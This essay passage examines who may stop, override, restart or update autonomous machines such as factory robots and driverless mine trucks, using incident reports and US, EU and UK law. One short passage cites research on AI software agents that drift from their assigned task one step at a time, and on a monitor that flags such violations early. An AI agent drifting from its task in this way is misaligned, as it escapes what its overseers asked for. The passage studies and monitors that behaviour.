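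But his own railway material suggests another explanation, that who may stop a machine depends on how dangerous stopping it is. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if somebody pulls it at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can stop at once or first bring the train to a platform so that people can get off safely. The network is just as spread out in both places and the passengers are the same, but stopping between stations is more dangerous. The process plant also supports this explanation, since it can have a single owner, site and control room, and still only trained operators may shut it down.

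Taking away passengers' ability to stop a train has its own risks. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm and saw nothing happen, and about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that it had reached anyone. If a plant lets workers report a robot but not stop it, somebody has to answer them quickly.

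Even a large network can give many people the authority to stop a train. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required engine-drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction to carry detonators, small charges that a passing wheel sets off. Any of them could clip one to the rail without anyone else's help, and a driver who ran over it had to stop. If no other signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal too. Giving many people authority becomes a problem when several must act together to achieve one stop, or when each can halt only part of what is going wrong.

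By that test, a factory robot is closer to the escalator than to the AI agent. Its body is in one place, and one press stops every part that could hit somebody. But last night's version of its software may also be running on the supervisor's nineteen other robots and in other plants. The worker can stop one robot, the plant manager can park all twenty, and only the vendor can withdraw the version everywhere. Perez therefore seems right about the cause of the trouble but too pessimistic about the robot in the aisle.

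### A turn that only the control system showed

Keeping authority in one place doesn't solve the problem either, as a collision at an Australian mine shows. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, the state regulator's incident report no. 226, describes a night shift at an open pit where driverless trucks were hauling waste. A control room operator directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop to line up under an excavator's bucket. The intersection was in the control system, but no sign or marking on the ground alerted the drivers of other vehicles to it.

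A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver didn't know that the truck was about to turn across the cart's path. The driver tried to get clear after realising this. The truck also detected the cart, but it was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not avoid the collision. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged.

One person had clear authority over the truck's route, but this did not help the water cart driver. The cart had a display for following the truck's path, yet the driver was still not fully aware of the truck's intended path. A remote stop button in the cab would probably have been useless, because the driver would have had no reason to press it until the truck began to turn. At 40 km/h a truck covers about 11 metres a second, so if the driver took 1.5 seconds to notice the turn and press the button, the truck would travel nearly 17 metres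 before the brakes came on.

WorkSafe Western Australia lists among the direct causes that the mine released the loop for use in the control system without marking the intersection on the ground or communicating what it was for. It also faults the mine's process for planning and assigning roads. The driver needed information first. Anyone who can send a machine somewhere new ought to have to tell the people already there, and a plant's rules on who may decide what should include that duty alongside the power to stop.

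### The American rules

US federal law assigns the power to stop more clearly in the process industries than anywhere else. The process-safety rule, which covers plants that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals, requires employers to assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who must carry it out safely and in time. This makes sense where an untrained person could make a reactor more dangerous by stopping it. The rule does much less for an employee who smells gas first but isn't a qualified operator.

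That employee has a right to refuse work, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* in 1980. The case came from an appliance factory in Ohio, where a wire screen caught parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers had to go out on the screen, and in 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Less than two weeks later, two other workers refused a foreman's order to work on it. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files.

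The Court upheld a Labor Department regulation that forbids employers to punish such a refusal, but the conditions are narrow. The worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no time to go through the normal enforcement channels, and, where possible, have asked the employer to fix the problem first. The Court also stressed that the regulation does not let workers make the employer correct the hazard or clear other people out of the way. Workers can still lose their jobs if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably.

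The right therefore lets a worker walk away from a machine, but the machine can keep running after she leaves. This is poorly suited to a robot that shares an aisle with a dozen people, because the other eleven remain in danger. The door-line worker may not qualify for this protection, since a slow robot that brushes a rack is unlikely to put anyone in reasonable fear of death.

California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Perez explains that under the state's refinery rule, in effect since October 2017, employers must guarantee any employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. They must also guarantee the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The right to recommend a shutdown matters because an operator who turns down a recommendation has made a decision that somebody can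 later ask about, which would not be the case if nobody had been entitled to advise the operator.

The California rule deals sensibly with cases where stopping is itself dangerous, because it gives formal roles to both the person who knows something is wrong and the person who knows how to shut down safely. But it applies only to oil refineries. Neither it nor the federal process-safety rule would help the woman on the door line, whose employer can restrict the use of the red button more or less as it likes, provided the button is there and works.

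### European workers and supervisors

Workers in the European Union have somewhat stronger rights. The 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work protects people who leave a dangerous area in the face of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, much as the American regulation does. It also requires employers to make sure that workers can take appropriate steps, with the knowledge and equipment available, when serious and imminent danger threatens them or anyone else and their superior is out of reach. The employer may not penalise a worker for taking these steps unless the worker acted carelessly or negligently.

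This comes close to a general right to press the stop button, and it covers danger to other people. But a robot approaching its station at a strange angle isn't yet a serious and imminent danger, and a supervisor who answers his radio isn't out of reach. The worker clearly has the right to stop the robot only when the danger is so close that, given the robot's stopping distance, she may be too late.

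The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a remote supervisory function where relevant (Annex III, section 3.2.4). The function lets a supervisor stop the machine, restart it, or move it to a safe position. It must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, the area where the machine moves and works, and when the machine's protective devices are working.

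Under those limits, the supervisory function is meant for stopping the robot or moving it out of harm's way, not for overriding it to steer round an obstacle and keep a delivery on time. The supervisor on the door line also couldn't see the rack, so a robot built to the new rules would presumably need a camera feed or something similar before he could have these controls.

The regulation also includes two protections for people without a screen. Unsupervised machinery must give a warning by sound or light if a fault could endanger anyone, and the manufacturer's instructions for autonomous mobile machinery must describe its intended travel, working areas and danger zones. Neither provision would have protected the water cart, because the truck was operating as instructed and had no fault to signal, and no manual could have described a loop that the mine itself added to the control system.

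These rules cover what manufacturers must build. Article 5 of the regulation leaves member states to protect people who install or use machinery, as long as their rules don't require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. A robot with an excellent supervisory function would still comply if an employer assigned one supervisor to watch forty robots and told him never to stop one before the end of a shift.

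### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Under Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system (the firm that develops it) must build it so that the person overseeing it can disregard or override its output and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 covers deployers, which in a factory usually means the employer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

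Perez objects that the two articles don't settle who may order a halt, what evidence that requires, or what the consequences are if the halt comes too late. That is true, but Article 26 would have required the employer to choose someone and give that person authority, which is more than many plants have done.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable and the coverage. The rules for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as employment and critical infrastructure, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

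For robots, the change in which rules apply matters more than the delay. The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. When an AI system is high-risk because of its role in a Section B product, the only articles of the Act that apply to it directly are Article 6(1), which classifies it as high-risk, Article 60a, on testing in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or contain final provisions. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test schemes, can apply in a limited way later. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly.

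Article 14 should return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, applying by 2 August 2028, and they must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. They must also reflect Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover the provider's quality management, records, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The instruction to the Commission doesn't mention Article 26, which requires employers to give overseers authority and to suspend a risky system. Those duties have therefore been dropped for machinery before they ever applied.

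This is easy to miss in summaries of the new law. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) says that deployers of high-risk systems still have competence and training duties under Article 26, and separately notes that AI in machinery no longer falls directly under the high-risk rules. Both statements are correct, but a factory owner needs to read them together.

The Machinery Regulation's new AI requirements may also start to apply as late as about eighteen months after the regulation itself. Even then, they may not cover the software that caused the trouble on the door line. An AI system inside a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine needs assessment by an outside body. (A system that is itself the regulated product can also qualify.) Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent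 or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The learned controller is intended to deliver door parts, so it may fall outside that definition.

A component also counts if its failure endangers people or property. The manufacturer could reply that a failure of the learned controller endangers nobody, because the separate scanner and safety controller stop the robot whatever the learned controller does. That argument is sound from an engineering standpoint, and it would mean that the better a firm separates its safety equipment from its AI, the fewer of the rules on human oversight apply to the AI. The robot would still need an ordinary emergency stop.

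The move to Section B affects only AI that counts as high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour can be high-risk under the employment heading instead, and Article 26 will apply to it from December 2027. A plant might then have to appoint a competent overseer, with authority to intervene, for the software that decides which doors the woman fits, but not for the software that drives a robot past her.

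### What an inspector can halt

Inspectors are seldom present when a machine goes wrong, so their power to order a stop matters mostly in the hours and days afterwards, when a manager wants to restart the line and nobody yet knows what happened.

In the United States, a federal workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can tell the employer and the workers about it and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal district court for an order, but cannot close the plant. If the court halts the work, the statute, as quoted by Perez, requires it to let people stay to shut the operation down in "a safe and orderly manner". A different statute allows mine regulators to halt an operation by direct order. An American inspector can therefore do more about a driverless truck in a quarry than about a driverless cart in a car plant. This difference reflects the history of mining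 disasters more than the danger of either machine.

British inspectors can order a stop without going to court first. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls it. The danger need not be imminent, and the notice can take effect at once. The employer may appeal to an employment tribunal, but the work stays halted in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends the notice. This power is much easier to use than the American one against a robot that has behaved strangely but hurt nobody yet, though the inspector must still believe there is a risk of serious injury.

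A prohibition notice covers the activity the inspector is examining, but a fault in shared software calls for a broader power, like the one aviation regulators have. In March 2019, within days of the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator ordered every aircraft of that type out of service before anyone had established the cause. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines two measures that also cover a whole product. Recall aims to get machines back from their users, and withdrawal keeps machines in the supply chain off the market, but neither is designed to halt thousands of running robots within hours.

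Regulators who stop a whole class of machines can also expect a legal challenge. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and a court blocked the order, partly because officials had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. A robot maker would find that argument harder to make, because robots that run the same version of the same software share its faults, even if their loads and surroundings differ.

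### Filling in the table for one site

Unions can settle some questions that the law leaves open. The 1989 directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology, but it doesn't give them a veto. Hyundai Motor's union claimed something closer to a veto in January 2026, when it said that no humanoid robot would enter a plant without an agreement between labour and management. But such an agreement would give a worker the power to stop a robot already at work only if it granted that power explicitly, and a union that bargains only over jobs could easily leave it out.

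Suppose the door-line plant is in an EU country and bought its robots new in spring 2027. The table below shows who may stop or override one of them. "Law" marks what the rules already settle, and "Blank" marks what they leave the plant to decide, followed by an entry that would suit this site. The right to restart a robot is separate and needs its own table.

| Role | Stop | Override |
|---|---|---|
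| Worker fitting doors | Law: protects her if danger is serious and imminent and her superior is out of reach. Blank otherwise: may press the red button whenever the robot's behaviour worries her | Blank: none; asks the supervisor |
| Line operator | Law: as for any worker. Blank otherwise: may press the button, or ask for a normal stop to protect production | Blank: none; may ask the supervisor for another route |
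| Supervisor | Law: the robot must accept his remote stop. Blank on when he must use it: on any report of odd behaviour, before he investigates | Law: may move the robot to a safe position. Blank on deliveries: may choose another marked route |
| Maintenance worker | Law: the robot must have a power isolator, lockable where reconnection could endanger people. Blank on who holds the key: whoever is working on the robot | Blank: may move the robot by hand control after the supervisor hands it over |
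| Plant manager | Law: the employer must enable people to stop work and leave in serious, imminent danger. Blank on the fleet: may halt all twenty robots, and may not forbid a safety stop | Blank: may change delivery priorities, but not speed or distance limits |
| Integrator | Blank: may halt the installation while testing it on site | Blank: none during production |
| Manufacturer or software supplier | Law: the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall a machine that breaks the rules. Blank on running robots: must warn the plant at once, and may halt them remotely only by a method agreed beforehand | Blank: none |
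| Inspector | Law: national law sets the power to halt work | Blank: none |

The law applies in seven of the eight cells on stopping but in only one of the eight on overriding. Even there, it mostly settles what the machine must be able to do or how serious the situation must be before a worker is protected. The gap that mattered on the door line is in the first cell. One sentence in the plant's procedures would have filled it by telling the worker that she could press the button on a suspicion and that nobody would hold a short delivery delay against her.

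The supplier's authority to order a stop is harder to define, because the supplier may know about a software fault but can't see where the affected robots are. If it halts them all at once, one may be left blocking a fire exit. The plant could agree in advance that a remote stop sends each robot to the nearest marked bay, unless the fault makes driving there more dangerous than halting immediately.

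In the table, almost everyone may stop the robot, but almost no one may override it. Stop commands don't conflict, so letting more people give them does little harm beyond lost production. If two people send a robot in different directions, it may follow either command or alternate between them, so only one person at a time should have the power to override. Letting almost everyone stop the robot depends on this robot being safe to stop. If the plant replaced it with a humanoid that might fall when stopped, the table's first cell would need to specify the distance at which a worker should step back and call the supervisor. For a reactor, the better model is California's arrangement, in which anyone may recommend a shutdown and a qualified operator orders it.

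## Who may restart, bypass or change the system

Nearly everyone in the door-line plant may stop the robot. Suppose the worker presses the red button because the robot is pushing the rack, then kneels behind the rack to free a trapped bin. The line operator, who is fifteen metres away and low on doors, sees a stationary robot and an empty aisle. If the operator is also allowed to restart the robot, it could move again after about a minute, while the worker is still behind the rack.

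A needless restart can kill someone, which is worse than the production lost to a needless stop. Restarting a machine also takes more knowledge than stopping it. A person who has seen one thing wrong knows enough to stop it. Before a restart, somebody has to know that the fault is gone and that nobody is in the way, and a glance down the aisle isn't enough to confirm either.

American rules for offshore oil and gas separate the authority to stop work from the authority to restart it. Companies must let everyone on a facility stop work in the face of imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, according to the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. Work may resume only when the one person on the facility with "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger is over, and the company must record that decision in writing. Everyone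 must know who holds this authority, including when it passes to somebody else. If several facilities are working together, one person holds it for the whole operation. This arrangement would also suit a factory aisle shared by robots from three vendors.

### From standstill to motion

Before a robot is restarted, someone has to find out why it stopped, rather than reset it and see whether it stops again. On the door line, that means asking the worker why she pressed the button, because the logs don't record what she saw. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) criticises the habit in underground mines of resetting tripped power supplies and fans over days and weeks without investigating the root cause. The inspectorate asked mines whether they would accept two, four, nine or twelve trips. A factory could set its own limit by taking the robot out of service after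 a second unexplained stop in one shift.

Next, someone must account for everyone in the area, by name if the machine is large enough to hide a person. Anyone who must reach into the machine or work on it first isolates its energy by lockout, which means turning off a switch or valve that physically cuts the supply and padlocking it so that nobody can turn it back on. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires employers to have a lockout programme that prevents unexpected start-up and the release of stored energy. Under its standard, the worker who fitted a lock must remove it. If that worker is unavailable, the employer may direct someone else to do so, but only under a specific procedure with training.

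When each worker fits a personal lock, the machine can't start until the last worker has finished, so nobody has to remember who is inside. An emergency stop doesn't protect workers this way because anyone can release the button. In 2016 a worker at the Ajin car-parts plant in Alabama died when a robot started while she was in its cell. US shipyards must also have a coordinator who approves each lockout and its removal. According to the rule on FindLaw, the coordinator keeps a continuous log of who applied and removed each lockout.

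Cutting the power to a vehicle can let it move. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Unintended movement of haul truck* (2023) describes a truck that rolled forward when someone turned off its isolator, because no brake applied automatically. At Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine, a loaded autonomous truck moved during electrical maintenance and crushed a light vehicle parked beside it. According to AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle*, neither autonomous nor remote operation is thought to have moved the truck. Maintenance workers therefore have to secure the wheels and any raised load before they cut the power.

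Somebody then resets the emergency stop at the machine. Under European machinery law, releasing the button must not start the machine but only permit a restart. The person releasing it is standing beside the robot and may only want to check whether the button is stuck. A separate start command gives that person time to move away. The same reasoning applies to remote stops. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes a system from IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, that lets people stop a machine remotely but requires a manual reset, because a worker may be in a blind spot.

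The person at the machine still can't see everything. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US institute for occupational safety, describes a collision at a Western Australian mine in 2018. An autonomous truck had stopped on a ramp, and other trucks were passing it in a single lane. A worker got in, started it and drove into the path of a passing truck. Every component worked as intended, but the restarted truck took a while to begin broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver of the delay. Someone with a view of the other traffic therefore has to authorise the movement after the local reset.

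The last step is to record who authorised the restart, what they checked and what they believe caused the stop. This record matters most when nobody found the cause, because without it the next shift will treat another stop as the first. Mines in British Columbia must also report any uncommanded movement of autonomous equipment, according to the provincial government's *Weekly incident report* (2023).

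### The truck at Goonyella Riverside

In August 2023, an autonomous haul truck at the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Queensland was in position near an excavator when the haulage circuit lost communications. The excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator returned to the cab, communications came back and the truck began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator couldn't move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the digging arm. Nobody was hurt.

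Before the outage, the haulage system had the authority to move the truck. The truck stood still during the outage, but nobody had decided to stop it, so its instruction to reverse presumably remained in force. When the link returned, the system resumed the job, so in effect the restored network restarted the truck. The excavator operator, the person most at risk, had no say in whether it restarted.

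Jacques le Roux, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects (*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*). If so, repairing the truck could not have prevented a repeat. Le Roux said mine operators had to develop effective procedures and work with manufacturers on controls such as proximity detection. Jason Hill, a safety representative for the mining union, wanted a simple rule that no vehicle operates while a mineworker is on the ground in the area. That rule would have prevented the movement only if somebody or something had detected that the operator was out of the cab.

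The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asked other mines whether they require "positive comms" before start-up, meaning that each operator on the circuit must confirm by radio. This rule would most directly have kept the truck still, because the control room would have called the excavator, received no answer from the empty cab and left the truck where it was. The inspectorate also suggested detecting an empty seat, which could achieve the same without a radio call. Its other suggestion, an alarm before start-up, would only have given the operator a few seconds' warning.

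### Two trucks that had not lost contact

Two workers at a Western Australian mine had only a start-up alarm to warn them on 29 December 2019. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, describes how a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed and two autonomous trucks stopped. The control system projects a "safety bubble" around vehicles that have lost contact to keep trucks away from them. These two trucks were still in contact and had stopped because of the bubble around other vehicles nearby.

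People at the mine believed that every truck in the area had lost communications and could not resume by itself. They sent two operators to recover the trucks manually and gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles. As the operators were about to board, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact. Its bubble disappeared, and the two trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into one truck's cab, braked and switched to manual control. The other stepped out of the other truck's path.

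The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which they wait for an obstruction to clear and then continue. A truck is safe to approach only in "suspended" mode. While they were stopped, only the bubble held them in place, so anyone who deactivated the other vehicles could unknowingly release the trucks. The operators had been told to recover the trucks but had no control over them. Once the bubble disappeared, the haulage system controlled both trucks again until one operator took control from inside a cab.

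DMIRS notes that the operators did not observe the lights that showed each truck's mode, and that earlier communication faults may have made them less alert to danger. Requiring people to check the lights would have helped, but a better rule would require the control room to suspend a truck, and confirm that it has done so, before sending anyone to it. DMIRS also lists the ability of staff to override functions designed as critical safety controls as a contributing cause. Nobody should be able to remove a vehicle from the system while its bubble is holding back a truck that people are approaching.

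Both mines relied on a stop that lasted only as long as its cause. Engineers call a stop latched if it stays in force until someone resets it. Latching every stop would be a mistake, because the door-line robot may stop for passers-by a hundred times a day, and people who had to reset it each time would soon do it without looking. European machinery law allows automatic machines to restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard. That is reasonable when the scanner that detected a person arriving can also detect her leaving, but not after an outage, when people may have moved without the system detecting it.

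For the door line, the rights to restart might look like this.

| Why the robot stopped | Who checks and resets it | Who authorises motion |
|---|---|---|
| A person came too close | Nobody, if the scanner covers the whole danger area | Nobody; it resumes once the area is clear |
| Someone pressed the red button | Line operator, after speaking to whoever pressed it | Supervisor; plant manager if the person who pressed it objects |
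| The wireless link failed | Line operator, after checking the aisle | Supervisor, one robot at a time |
| Maintenance | Maintenance worker, who removes the lock | Supervisor |
| Second unexplained stop in a shift | Engineer, after finding the cause | Plant manager |

### Authority when the network fails

Steve Yates, an engineer with more than 35 years in industrial systems and edge computing, draws a broader lesson from Goonyella in *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (US National Society of Professional Engineers, 2026). He argues that for decades the small computer that controls a reactor's valves has held its own safety rules, while the network has only monitored or coordinated it. Firms that add AI often run the model at the machine but rely on equipment in the cloud to limit and record its decisions. When the link fails, the model keeps deciding without those limits.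 Even a link with 99.9% availability can be down for 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. Yates therefore wants authority to "reside where consequences occur", with limits and logs that work locally and are reconciled with the central system afterwards.

Goonyella doesn't support Yates's argument for moving authority to the truck as well as he suggests. The danger there came when the truck reconnected, and at the Western Australian mine the two trucks had never disconnected. Letting the trucks decide to carry on would have made both incidents more likely. Yates rightly asks what governed the Goonyella truck's return to autonomous operation, but moving authority to the truck wouldn't answer that question unless the truck could also tell that someone was on foot.

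Central control has advantages. A truck's sensors don't cover the whole pit, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that trucks' obstacle detection works poorly in reverse. Rio Tinto told them that its autonomous sites had 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours, against 2.76 at its manual sites. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, haul-truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which it introduced autonomous trucks. These are company figures, and the sites may differ in other ways. They also compare centrally controlled trucks with human drivers, so we can't tell from them whether those trucks would be safer if their onboard systems had more authority.

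The control room is a weak point too. One controller interviewed for earlier research described looking after 25 trucks on average, and another researcher saw controllers work for up to six hours without a break. A network outage can coincide with a sliding truck and a breakdown. Stopping trucks locally when the link fails carries its own danger. Jimblebar's trucks stopped immediately when they lost the network, and often left their lanes. Coal Age (2018) describes a gentler response, in which a haulage system checks for data at least once a second and slows the truck if confirmation from its sensors is missing.

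Yates is right that stops, limits and records should work without a network. Permission to move again should require both a local check for people and a central check for traffic. These checks could cause long delays. If one person takes five minutes to check each of 25 stopped trucks, the last truck waits for more than two hours. A mine could reduce the delay by letting the control room release trucks remotely wherever radio calls and access records account for everyone, and by sending someone to check only where a person has left a cab. Under this rule, the truck beside the excavator at Goonyella would have waited while most of the others went back to work.

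### Running with a safeguard switched off

Suppose loose plastic wrap keeps triggering the scanner on one side of the door-line robot, and a modified mounting is two days away. Somebody proposes bypassing the scanner on that side by switching it off until the mounting arrives.

The supervisor shouldn't approve the scanner bypass alone, because he is responsible for the deliveries. A safety engineer who understands what the scanner protects against should decide, with the plant manager's agreement if the bypass will last beyond the shift. The approval should expire at a stated time, and the safety controller should preferably stop the robot then if nobody has restored the scanner. Any extension should need a new decision, because automatic renewal would make the bypass a permanent change that nobody has assessed.

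Whatever replaces the scanner has to protect people as well as the scanner did. A barrier that keeps people out would work, although the plant would lose part of the aisle. A lower speed wouldn't be enough, because the robot still couldn't detect a person on that side. A written instruction to stay clear would be much weaker protection than a barrier.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019. Three semi-autonomous bulldozers were working in marked slots with no collision-avoidance system in operation. The mine relied on a rule that no manually operated machine should work in an active slot. An excavator gradually moved along the rock face into an active slot while the trainee supervising the bulldozers was dealing with a fault on another machine. A bulldozer reversed into the excavator, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways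 and kept driving into it, still heading for its programmed position. The bulldozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator was uninjured.

Escorts are a common substitute when a vehicle lacks the equipment that makes it visible to autonomous trucks, but they can fail in ordinary ways. The Government of British Columbia reports that a loader operator waiting for a guide saw a supervisor drive into an autonomous zone and followed. The supervisor heard the loader, got the operator to pull over and led the loader out.

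Closing a bypass means restoring the safeguard and testing it, in this case by placing a test object in the scanner's field and confirming that the robot stops. The shipyard lockout log would be a good model for the paperwork, with added entries for the expiry time and the substitute protection. Incoming staff should see every open entry at the shift handover. But a log can't cover bypasses that nobody knows about. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that a software error at one mine let a controller bypass an interlock and dump a truck's load at a closed crusher.

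### A new version overnight

A software or map update can change how a machine behaves without changing how it looks. At a Western Australian mine in May 2018, someone incorrectly updated the boundary of an autonomous drill's working area. The drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. The workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a manned drill, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. A plant that requires approval only for new software would allow a boundary change like this without approval.

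Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that mines put considerable effort into testing each update before installing it, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. A representative of Modular, a supplier of haulage systems, told Coal Age that the company ran thousands of tests on a release and tried to reproduce unexplained events from the field. But a supplier's tests are unlikely to cover the details of a particular site, such as a rack beside one of its stations.

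Under the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a state code of practice, mine operators should set up a process for managing changes and seek advice if specifications or components change after commissioning. This works when the mine makes the change. On the door line, the vendor made the change overnight, so the vendor should have had to ask the plant. The code allows the parties to divide responsibilities differently if they define and agree on them.

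A retrained model is harder to review than conventional software because an engineer can't compare the old and new versions line by line. The vendor can report test results but can't list every way the robot will now act differently, so the plant has to test its behaviour. It could replay recorded deliveries in simulation, then run one robot on the new version for several shifts while the other nineteen keep the old one. Engineers would compare how close the robots came to racks and how often they backed away. The plant and its suppliers must separately determine whether the change counts as a substantial modification in law.

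The employer should make the final decision on whether to install a change, after the integrator has assessed its effect on the site. The offshore rules in the eCFR are a useful model. Before a significantly modified facility starts up, the company must confirm that its procedures are adequate and that operating staff have finished their training. It must also document and date each change and keep the records for two years. An urgent safety fix is the hardest case, because waiting leaves a known fault in service. The vendor could tell the plant to park the affected robots until the plant accepts the fix. This would reduce production but avoid introducing untested behaviour into an occupied aisle.

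Yates asks in the NSPE article what happens if a supplier updates or recalls a model while a machine is disconnected. A robot that has spent a week in the repair bay may return running a version the vendor has since withdrawn, so the supervisor should check the version before authorising the robot to move. The worker fitting doors also needs to know about changes. If someone had told her that morning that the robot was trialling new software, she would have had a reason to report its first odd approach.

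## When people should intervene, and whether they do

A worker fitting doors can report a robot's odd approach with almost no disruption to the plant, but pressing the red button halts deliveries. Managers who let her press it whenever she is worried still haven't told her when she should. That depends on how much time there is and who else can see the problem.

### Time to act and a view of the problem

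As the separation example showed, only the scanner can act fast enough to protect someone who steps into the robot's path. People can help with slower dangers. If the robot is leaning on a loaded rack, the worker beside it may have five or ten seconds to act, and nobody else can see the rack tilt. She should press the stop button before calling the supervisor.

Slow changes are harder to catch because one person rarely sees enough of them. Suppose each robot broke off its approach once in 200 deliveries before the update and now does so once in 40. The worker at station four, who receives 100 deliveries a day, would see two or three broken-off approaches a day instead of one every other day, and she could easily put that down to chance. Across all twenty robots the daily count would rise from 10 to 50, which is too large a rise to be chance, but the supervisor would learn of it only if somebody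 was counting.

Perez describes the same difficulty with software assistants that drift from their task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a stop. He cites a study of AI agents in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. A program that counted broken-off approaches could give a similar warning in a plant. The supervisor would then decide whether to slow the robots, park them or ask for the old version back.

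Supervisors also have to settle conflicting orders. The fleet software may send a robot to station four while a maintenance worker is radioing for the aisle to be kept empty. The plant can settle most such conflicts in advance with a rule that an instruction to stay still prevails until the person who gave it withdraws it. The supervisor then has to settle only conflicts such as two deliveries that can't both be on time.

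| Time available | Example | What or who detects it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Someone steps in front of the robot | Scanner | Automatic protective stop |
| Several seconds | The robot pushes a loaded rack | Worker beside it | Emergency stop, then a call to the supervisor |
| Minutes | Two people want the robot in different places | Supervisor | Hold the robot until they agree |
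| Hours or days | Broken-off approaches become more common | Anyone with records for the whole fleet | Slow or park the robots, or restore the old version |

Sharma and Pursiainen would require a person's approval before an automated system restores service after a failure, when time is less of a constraint, because a mistake then could do major harm. They also warn that a stream of alerts can overwhelm operators, and that stress narrows people's attention and lowers their tolerance for complexity. A supervisor will therefore handle an emergency better if the plant leaves him few decisions to make.

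### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose a fault threatens only equipment or products. Stopping costs C whether or not the fault turns out to be real. Carrying on costs nothing if the fault is harmless, but loses H if it isn't, where H is the loss that a stop would have avoided. If p is the chance of that loss, carrying on costs pH on average, so stopping is cheaper whenever pH is greater than C. The break-even chance is

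p* = C/H

For example, a robot arm loads heavy castings into a milling machine, and a sensor reading suggests that its gripper may be working loose. Stopping to check would cost $8,000 in lost output. A dropped casting would wreck the machine and cost $400,000. The operator should therefore stop the arm if the chance of a drop is above 8,000/400,000, or 2%.

Most people would find 2% surprisingly low. If operators stop the arm at exactly that level of risk, 49 out of 50 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. The 50 stops together cost $400,000, the same as the one accident they prevent. A manager who treats each unnecessary stop as a mistake will teach operators to wait until they are fairly sure of an accident. An operator who waits for a 50% chance is accepting an average loss of $200,000 to save $8,000.

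A stop may also do damage of its own, or come too late. If q is the chance that the stop causes damage costing D, and e is the chance that it prevents the loss, the threshold becomes

p* = (C + qD)/(eH)

If halting the arm in mid-swing has a 5% chance of ruining a $100,000 part, the expected cost of stopping rises by $5,000 and the threshold rises to 3.25%. If the stop would also come too late half the time, the threshold doubles to 6.5%. For a chemical process, damage from the stop can be the largest factor. With the same C and H, a 10% chance that an abrupt halt ruins a $2 million batch puts the threshold at 52%, even if the stop always works. The operator should then look for a gentler way to stop.

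Nobody at a machine can tell a 2% chance from a 4% one, so engineers need to do this arithmetic beforehand and turn it into a warning sign an operator can recognise, such as a second vibration alarm within an hour. They would base the rule on how often that alarm has preceded a failure, but there are usually too few records to establish that the risk is low. Even fifty harmless alarms in a row don't show that the risk is below 2%. If the true chance of failure were nearly 6%, this would still happen one time in twenty.

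### Why injuries stay out of the formula

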